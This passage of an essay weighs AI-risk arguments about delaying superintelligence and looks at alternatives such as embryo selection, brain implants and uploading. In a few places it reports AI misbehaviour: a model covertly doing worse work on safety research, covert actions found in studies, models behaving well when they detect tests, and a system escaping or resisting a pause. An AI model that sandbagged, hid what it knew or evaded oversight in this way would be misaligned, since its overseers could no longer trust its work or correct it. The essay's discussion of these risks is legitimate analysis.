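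OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes layered safeguards working against a smaller danger. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a good example for Sandberg's argument, because one layer failed and people caught the problem at the next. It worked because OpenAI could still pause the model after the failures, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a model that would prevent people from pausing it.

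Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, extends the idea from one company to all of society. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders while keeping power spread out. The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Bostrom had similarly proposed in 2002 that protective technologies be developed before dangerous ones. Mindplex reports that the idea came up in January's debate as a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

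Goertzel prefers d/acc to e/acc. The software designer Mark Miller defended a similar position against Yudkowsky in *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, arguing for decentralised power and for keeping human institutions as AI develops. Distributed power appeals to people with extropian sympathies. It also guards against the danger that the people in charge may misuse the AI, which central control makes worse.

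Shapira says he would love the future that Buterin describes but can't see how it would stay balanced once many groups had superhuman AI. Goertzel answered that a network of superintelligences could share thoughts directly, and that cooperation would be more efficient for them than fighting. Even so, the machines could cooperate with one another and leave people out. When Shapira asked about this, Goertzel agreed that his hopes depend on the individual machines caring about humans. Goertzel worries most about the months between the first AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might race to upgrade their own machines.

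Defence works best when it can keep up with attack. Researchers can improve a vaccine faster than the virus changes, and the virus doesn't think. Defenders against a superintelligence would need AI of about the same ability, and they would have to trust it to do its best for them. The covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research found are a problem for this plan, because people can't rely on a defender that withholds what it knows.

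## The cost in lives of delaying superintelligence

People will die while superintelligence is delayed, so even someone who thinks it might well kill everyone could have a reason to build it soon. Yudkowsky once gave those deaths as a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates them at 170,000 a day and tries to work out how much risk of extinction they would justify taking.

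Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that goes well would cure ageing. He also adopts a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes only by how they affect people who already exist. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a "striking evolution" in his thinking, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI safety an academic field. Bostrom says he is working out what one moral view implies, and that it isn't the view he would endorse all things considered.

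### The surgery analogy

Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that refusing to play roulette keeps people safe, while those who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of other causes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but cumulative daily risk of death. The patient might die during the operation, but if it works they gain many years in better health. They might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, if they think they will live long enough.

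In his simplest model, people must launch a superintelligence at once or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

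(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 90%, for example, the expected remaining lifespan is 140 years, more than three times what people have now. This figure combines a 10% chance that people live for another 1,400 years on average with a 90% chance that they all die that day. When a reader described 97% as the acceptable risk under the model, Bostrom replied that this would be highly misleading, because the model shows only when life expectancy goes up.

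The limit also depends on how good the outcome would be. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33%.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's timing model has four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
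- *p*₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, from 20% to 18% and so on, then *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The expected remaining lifespan with a launch after *t* years is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

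The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

The best time to launch superintelligence is when the harm from waiting another year equals the benefit. Suppose the risk from launching now is 30%, and another year of research would reduce it by about 3 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, each losing a 70% chance of a very long life, which is an average loss of 1.75 percentage points across the population. Waiting is worthwhile because the reduction in risk is larger than this loss. If the risk were 10%, another year would reduce it by only 1 point, while the loss from deaths would be 2.25 points, so it would be better to launch.

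In general, if *P* is the current risk, gain and cost balance when:

*rP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*)

The small term *m*₁ stands for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243/0.1304 ≈ 19%

The starting risk *p*₀ doesn't appear in this result. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should launch once it is down to 19%, whether it began at 20% or at 95%. The starting risk determines only how long that takes:

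*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 8 months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is about 9.4 years. If the risk is already below 19%, it is best not to wait.

In the 50% case, about 21% of the people now alive would die during the nine-year wait, and the survivors would then face a 19% risk of extinction. A person's chance of reaching the long life would still rise from 50% to about 64%, so even someone who cared only about their own lifespan would want to wait.

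People who repeated the calculation a year later would get a shorter delay, because the risk would have fallen while the launch threshold stayed the same. One reader on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, had worried that they would get the same delay again, so the wait would never end.

The speed of safety research has an odd effect on the answer. The waits in this table come from the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the formula.

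| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Under the model, the best delay is short if safety research is fast, because the work is soon finished, and also if it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If researchers were learning almost nothing, the best choice would be to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

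Yudkowsky could accept the whole model and still want a long halt. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, and if it doesn't fall at all, people should never launch. He and Bostrom would then disagree about the numbers to put into the formula. (The table in the paper contains one error, which a reader found by rerunning the model. A risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year should give a wait of 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

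### The death rate matters more than the 1,400 years

Bostrom told a critic that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but it makes little difference to the timing. If a successful superintelligence gave people only 200 years, the threshold would drop from 19% to 15%, and if it gave them a million, the threshold would still be 19%. Once the possible gain in lifespan is very large, the timing depends on the chance of living to receive it.

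The figure for *m*₀ matters much more, and it is too high for the near future. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, as if the young were as likely to die next year as the old. With the actual death rate, the launch threshold today would be about 6% instead of 19%. The correction shrinks as the people now alive grow older and die at a higher rate, but for the next decade or so the model considerably overstates the number of lives lost by waiting.

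Better medicine would lower the death rate further. Suppose that doctors could cut it to 1 in 200 without superintelligence. The threshold would then be about 4%, and all the waits would lengthen:

| Risk today | Wait with a death rate of 1 in 40 | Wait with a death rate of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 16 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 24 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 29 years |

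Bostrom accepts this point and adds that the treatments don't need to exist yet. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence for fifty years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. Research on ageing that doesn't depend on superintelligence therefore also allows more time for safety research.

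### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as worth the same as next year. Economists often discount later benefits, meaning they give them less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose much of their value, so people have less reason to hurry. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

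Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which is a reason to launch sooner. But with the same discount rate and pace of research, people should not launch at a risk above about 34%, however good that life would be, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching it.

If life after the launch would be twice as good, discounting shortens the wait instead, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait in the 50% case from 7.7 years to 5.7.

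Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He models this by valuing a lifespan of *x* years in proportion to *x* raised to the power 0.74, a middling figure from studies of how people value length of life. On this scale, doubling a life makes it only 67% more valuable, which is not enough to justify a 50% chance of immediate death.

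| Assumptions, each added to those above | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The waits change little, and Bostrom takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But his risk aversion is mild. In the simple choice between now and never, someone using the same power of 0.74 would still launch at a 92% risk of immediate death. The studies concerned lifespans that people can imagine, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues up to 1,400 years. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as valuable as 40 would refuse any risk above 50%.

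### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely. Researchers could then examine the real system instead of guessing what it would be like, and could use it to help with their work. They would soon solve the easier problems, and progress would slow again.

In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two periods when the risk falls fastest, and the risk at launch would then be about 26%.

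Bostrom also considers speeding up the development of AGI. Suppose that it would normally take five years and that the risk today is 20%. In two of his scenarios, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, so that launch would come 3.7 years earlier than normal. This is the reasoning behind his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down before they deploy it at scale.

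The advice to hurry depends on the rates of 70% and 25%, which are assumptions. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra was covertly doing worse work on some safety research is a reason to doubt that an untrusted system would help much in making itself safe. Yudkowsky's worry about a single try also applies, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might escape while researchers were still studying it, and then the pause would start too late.

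Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he puts present leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years in his scenario. A longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

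### Testing before launch

A fixed date makes little sense if people can learn how dangerous the system is, so Bostrom adds safety tests. He supposes that nobody knows the risk when AGI arrives, and that it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80% fails 80% of the time. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth.

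Before any test, the average risk is 50%. A single failure would raise it to about 80%, and a single pass would lower it to about 20%, because safer systems are more likely to pass. People can then launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones. In one scenario, testing doubles the average delay from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years but slightly increases the risk.

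This analysis assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail these tests. But a system whose goals depended on being released might behave well whenever it detected a test, and current models often do detect them. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a pass would be very weak evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

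### The old, the sick and the young

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict of interest between people with different life expectancies. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and each person's death rate is constant, someone who can expect to live ten more years should want a launch in four months, when the risk is about 48%. Someone who can expect to live sixty more years should want to wait almost thirteen years, until the risk is down to 13%.

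Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Old and sick people can't wait long, and poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says poor people still tend to have fewer years left than rich people because their life expectancy is lower.

The old are not obviously worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

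A person might also think that about seventy years make a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits that it would make the optimal delay considerably longer, because the young would have a normal lifespan to lose and the old would have little to gain. He suspects that people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove. He again cites the hospital patients over 80 who would give up hardly any of their remaining time for excellent health, and adds that those still alive a year later would give up even less.

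Many old people would rather delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. The love may be equal, but the young and the old don't stand to lose the same amount. A failed early launch would take sixty years from a grandchild, while a delay might take a few bad years and the chance of many good ones from a grandparent.

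### "Astronomical Waste" and the people who might live later

On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom applied this view to technological delay in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". In a summary on his website, he describes suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" when an advanced civilisation could have used their energy to support worthwhile lives.

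Each year of delay wastes more energy, but the waste from any realistic delay is tiny compared with what would remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that a civilisation that survives can flourish for a billion years, each as good as the last. A delay of ten million years, which is longer than human history, would lose 1% of that. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about as much, so it would justify a delay of about that length. Bostrom summarises the older paper's result similarly in his 2026 paper, writing that even very long delays can in theory be best on the impersonal view if they reduce existential risk.

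That doesn't mean waiting for ever, because a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first. To account for this, the timing formula can use the yearly chance of extinction from other causes in place of the yearly death rate. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, an invented figure, and that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 38 years, with a risk at launch of about 0.9%, compared with 9.4 years and 19% on the person-affecting view.

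Both views have conclusions that are hard to accept. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking that claim literally. A government that did so could let huge numbers of people die for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

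The person-affecting view has the opposite fault. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, nobody now alive would have worse health or a shorter life, so there would be little to regret under this version of the view.

Bostrom also meant to analyse the timing of superintelligence from an impersonal perspective. In the introductory note to the LessWrong version, he says he set that work aside to keep the text from growing and that it "might never get done".

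### The argument over counting only the living

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett and others defend giving most of the weight to people alive today. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one defender of this position argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and that LessWrong's readers avoid the subject even though their own parents are among those people. On this view, it is wrong to give everyone now alive negligible weight because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years.

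Someone else in the discussion argued that most people already think this way, because birth rates are falling worldwide, political debate is almost entirely about the living, and emissions keep rising despite decades of worry about the climate. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked the question in its simplest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Birth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a couple who want no children may still be horrified at the thought that nobody will have any. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and he was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to the next generation. Both observations are compatible with people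 caring about the future much less than about their families, but more than the model allows.

Even a modest concern for the future makes the best wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 on the selfish plan, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. People who reject both pure views will probably find this result more useful than anything in the paper's own tables.

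Habryka's main complaint was that the assumptions determine the conclusion. He argued that if only the living count, and only AI can save them from death, then obviously they should gamble on AI, and he called the rest "fancy dress-up work". He added that an earlier generation with the same outlook might have risked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. He is right that the assumptions favour haste, but they don't determine the timing, and they lead to a nine-year wait when the risk is 50% and research is going reasonably well.

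Bostrom defended the exercise as a way to break a complicated problem into parts. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible position, or one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would quote the analogy and the motto as arguments for speed and drop the qualifications. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

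Another reader drew a comparison from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. So a 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as a plan certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second plan an atrocity, yet it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, and that the second plan would also have very unequal results. Those are good reasons to reject the second plan, but they don't make the first more attractive to someone who wants humanity to survive.

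### Fates that an average leaves out

In Bostrom's models, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. A commenter called cousin_it described another possibility, in which powerful people succeed in making the AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever. Some of the victims might be worse off than if they had died. A successful launch would then have negative value for many people, and a longer lifespan would make it worse. This objection doesn't depend on concern for future generations, since the victims would be people now alive.

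Even without cruelty, the benefits might not reach everyone. If only a tenth of the population got the treatments, the average lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would face the full risk and gain nothing. Bostrom discusses how the best timing differs between groups, but he says little about who would receive the benefits, noting only that the leading country and the developers might gain more than others.

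Haggstrom's strongest objection concerns consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, but not everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom said that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, and that an unfair process will probably decide the outcome anyway.

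A dying person could make the same objection to delaying superintelligence, since the delay may lead to their death and nobody asked for their consent. But the two cases differ if people have only the negative rights that Sandberg defends, because those rights don't oblige anyone to build a machine that might save the dying person.

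## Enhancing people before or instead of building superintelligence

A transhumanist who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build soon can look to human enhancement for some of the same benefits. Smarter people might work out how to build superintelligence safely, and people who aged more slowly would have less reason to hurry. Four technologies might help: selecting embryos by their genes, linking brains to computers, uploading minds, and repairing the damage caused by aging.

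### Why Yudkowsky trusts people more than machines

Yudkowsky does not trust any method of building an AI from scratch, but he said in the January 2026 debate that he had "some hope" for making people more intelligent. According to Stellar Moments, he reasons that many people are friendly to begin with, and anyone who makes a friendly person smarter can check whether that person is still friendly. A developer who gets a small AI to say the right things learns much less, because the AI's real aims may become apparent only once it is vastly smarter than the developer.

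Part of this advantage comes from biology. People already vary a good deal in intelligence while sharing the same basic brain design. Someone with an IQ of 140 loves their children in much the same way as someone with an IQ of 100. AI developers have no comparable evidence about what happens to a machine's goals as it becomes superhuman.

Yudkowsky hopes that smarter people could solve alignment, so he sees enhancement as a slower and safer way to reach superintelligence. How useful it could be depends on how much smarter people can become, and how soon.

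### Selecting embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A company can now read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score for a trait. The score adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in large studies. According to *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026), such scores explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. The parents choose among embryos they have already produced, and no genes are edited.

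If parents pick the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, they can expect the child's IQ to exceed that of an average embryo by:

gain = 15 × *r* × *e*ₙ / √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The correlation between the polygenic score and intelligence is *r*, and its square is the share of the differences in intelligence that the score explains. *e*ₙ is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The √2 is there because siblings resemble one another, so their polygenic scores have only half the variance of the whole population's.

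Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, did this calculation and tested it on embryos simulated from the genomes of real adults. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ (*r* ≈ 0.21). With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points, and with ten it was about 3.

Extra embryos add little, because *e*ₙ rises slowly. Karavani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. That figure comes from an approximate formula, and the exact ratio is about 2.1. Better scores help more. If a score explained four times as much of the variance, the gain would double.

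Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, had been more hopeful. They estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, and expected selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. Their figure in effect assumes a genetic score that explains half of all differences in intelligence, and no score has explained nearly that much. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used 2016–17 data to put the upper bound at 9 points, assuming researchers could find the effect of every common variant. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues for a ceiling of about 6 points, because genes predict less of the difference between siblings than between strangers.

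Parents can now pay companies to help them choose embryos using predictions for thousands of diseases and some other traits, as Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, advertised a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have used an average embryo gain half of that, or about 7 points.

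| Estimate | Share of differences explained | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| The Infinitesimal, ceiling | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, score on sale in 2026 | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% (implied) | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The gains in the table come from the formula, so some differ slightly from the published ones. Nucleus's own figures match the formula almost exactly, so the company calculated them correctly if the 19% is right.

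Nucleus's commercial score surprisingly exceeds The Infinitesimal's ceiling, probably because Nucleus adjusted for noise in the test it used to check the score. About 40,000 siblings had taken this short verbal and numerical test, and people who retake such a test often get a different result. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, as retests suggest, the unadjusted share is between 11% and 12%, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about the child's ability and not about a noisy test of it, but it assumes that whatever the test measures consistently is general intelligence.

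The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately predict which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog is right to object even if the average gain is real. With a score that explains 19% of the differences in IQ, 95% of children would score within about 26 IQ points of the prediction. When Karavani and colleagues studied large families with adult children, the child with the best genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, and height is much easier to predict than IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

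*Questions and answers on our paper*, from the Carmi Lab, which led the 2019 study, lists further reasons to expect smaller gains in practice. Older women produce fewer embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. The scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry. Parents who also select for health give up part of the gain in intelligence. Genes associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with anorexia and autism, so parents might unknowingly select for those conditions.

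A gain of 7 points would still matter for research if enough parents wanted it. Among 100,000 children of typical parents, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. About 450 would if all the parents had used Nucleus's score to pick the best of ten embryos and the score worked as advertised. But City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the number of screened children at hundreds worldwide in 2025, the oldest just over five, and the cost of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052.

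To get far beyond the human range, people would have to select embryos repeatedly. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a method that Carl Shulman proposed in 2009. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos, and repeat the cycle. This would fit several generations into a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up, and might raise intelligence by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Conception, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to make eggs from blood cells. Even if it succeeded tomorrow, the first children born after many rounds of selection would take years to grow up. They would also be the first people with so many rare combinations of genes, and nobody could know in advance whether they would be healthy.

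### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to keep up with AI by merging with it. He forecasts that in the 2030s they will connect the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud and do part of their thinking there. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with a similar hope. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE cover story about the company's first patient, describes Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one. Natasha Vita-More also argued at the January debate that people should merge with AI instead of fearing it.

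Musk argues that people can take in a picture almost at once but can only give a computer information slowly, by talking or moving their fingers. He thinks that if an implant made this link fast enough, an AI could work as another layer of the person's own mind. The person would then become more capable as the AI did, and nobody would have to control a separate, smarter being.

Present implants are much more modest. Surgeons place electrodes in or on a paralysed person's brain. The electrodes record activity as the person tries to move, and software turns the recordings into cursor movements or key presses. In a 2026 study described by Mass General Brigham, two participants typed by trying to move their fingers, with each finger position standing for a letter, and a language model corrected the text. One, who has the nerve disease ALS, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong.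 The other, who is paralysed from the neck down, reached 47 characters a minute, or about nine words. Able-bodied people of the first participant's age text at about 27 words a minute, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's users have typed at 40 words a minute and that the company hopes to reach 140 in a trial that decodes speech. Neuralink said it had seven users in June 2025, when Neurotech Reports (2025) judged it far behind its older rival Blackrock Neurotech. Surgeons in London alone implanted another seven between October and December that year, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Neuralink had 21 users by January 2026 and more than 30 by late November.

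In that month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational and that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part. If the number of users kept growing as fast as it has since June 2025, it would pass a million around the end of 2036. A rival's chief executive told The Debrief that she takes Neuralink's "high-volume" production to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands.

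This is a great improvement for someone who cannot move or speak, but it is therapy rather than enhancement. Most people already talk at about 140 words a minute, so if Neuralink hits its target, a healthy user will communicate with a computer about as fast as by speaking to it. Present devices detect attempts to move. They don't add memory or help anyone reason, and connecting an AI to the parts of the brain responsible for memory and reasoning would require scientists to understand far more about how the brain stores a thought.

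A faster link might not keep people in charge. Suppose a person working with an AI makes a tenth of the decisions, and the AI makes the rest a thousand times faster than the person could. The whole job gets only about ten times faster, because the AI spends nearly all its time waiting for the person. A rival AI working without a person would finish a hundred times sooner. Anyone competing with it would have to leave more and more decisions to their own AI, until they had little to do themselves.

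For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a good player with a program could beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the human partner added almost nothing.

Kurzweil can answer that the human part need not stay slow. If people gradually replaced their own thinking with faster parts, they would end up mostly non-biological and might keep pace with AI. This hope is coherent, but it goes far beyond an implant that lets someone type, and it depends on the added parts serving the person's goals. A fast connection to someone's brain does not align the AI at the other end, and if that AI has aims of its own, the connection gives it an excellent way to influence the person. Merging can therefore protect people from misaligned AI only if alignment is solved first, at least for the AI they merge with.

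### Uploading

An upload would be a human mind in software, with its quirks and values intact, at least at first. Anders Sandberg has argued for uploading for many years, and at the January debate he offered it as an alternative to building a superintelligence out of language models. He admits that it is slow and messy and takes a lot of computing power. But AI companies are driving down the cost of computing, which makes emulating a brain more practical.

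The three steps of scanning a brain, modelling it and running the model have advanced at different speeds. Biologists had traced the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons by 1986. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Another project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex in 2025. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

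Between the maps of the worm's brain and the fly's, the size of the largest complete brain map doubled roughly every four years. At that pace, a map of the human brain would be finished early in the next century. If AI sped up the work so that the size doubled every year, the human map would be finished around 2043. The amount of data is also a problem. When researchers at Harvard and Google imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it the same way would take up about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

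Modelling may turn out to be harder than scanning. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change as the animal learns. For decades after researchers mapped the worm's wiring, no one could use the diagram to reproduce its behaviour. Researchers have had more success with the fly, turning its wiring into a working simulation with very simple model neurons and correctly predicting which neurons make a fly feed or groom itself. But this is still a long way from simulating a fly that learns and ages like a particular real one, and an upload would have to preserve a particular person.

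Running the model is perhaps the least difficult part. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second if simple model neurons were enough. The largest supercomputers can now manage that. If the simulation had to follow the electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron, it would take about 10²², ten thousand times as many.

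Yudkowsky was more receptive to this idea than to anything else he heard in the debate. He imagined a hundred uploads of "extremely paranoid" people, who would modify one of themselves, watch what happened, and carefully work their way up to superintelligence, or at least until they could solve alignment. Uploads make this possible because, unlike a surgeon, someone editing software can save a copy first and restore it if the change goes wrong.

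The same property makes uploads dangerous. Whoever owned the computers could copy a willing worker a million times, or run one person a thousand times faster than everybody else. A fast upload with ordinary human ambition might seize power before anyone reacted. Yudkowsky's plan depends on choosing the hundred people well and keeping others from getting the method, and both are political problems.

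### Defeating ageing without superintelligence

David Wood, who argued with More about AI regulation, wants to make people less eager for superintelligence. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argues that despair about ageing makes people tolerate more risk from AI, because they assume that scientists will never defeat ageing unaided. He thinks they would lose a strong motive for recklessness if ordinary biotechnology and today's AI made visible progress against it.

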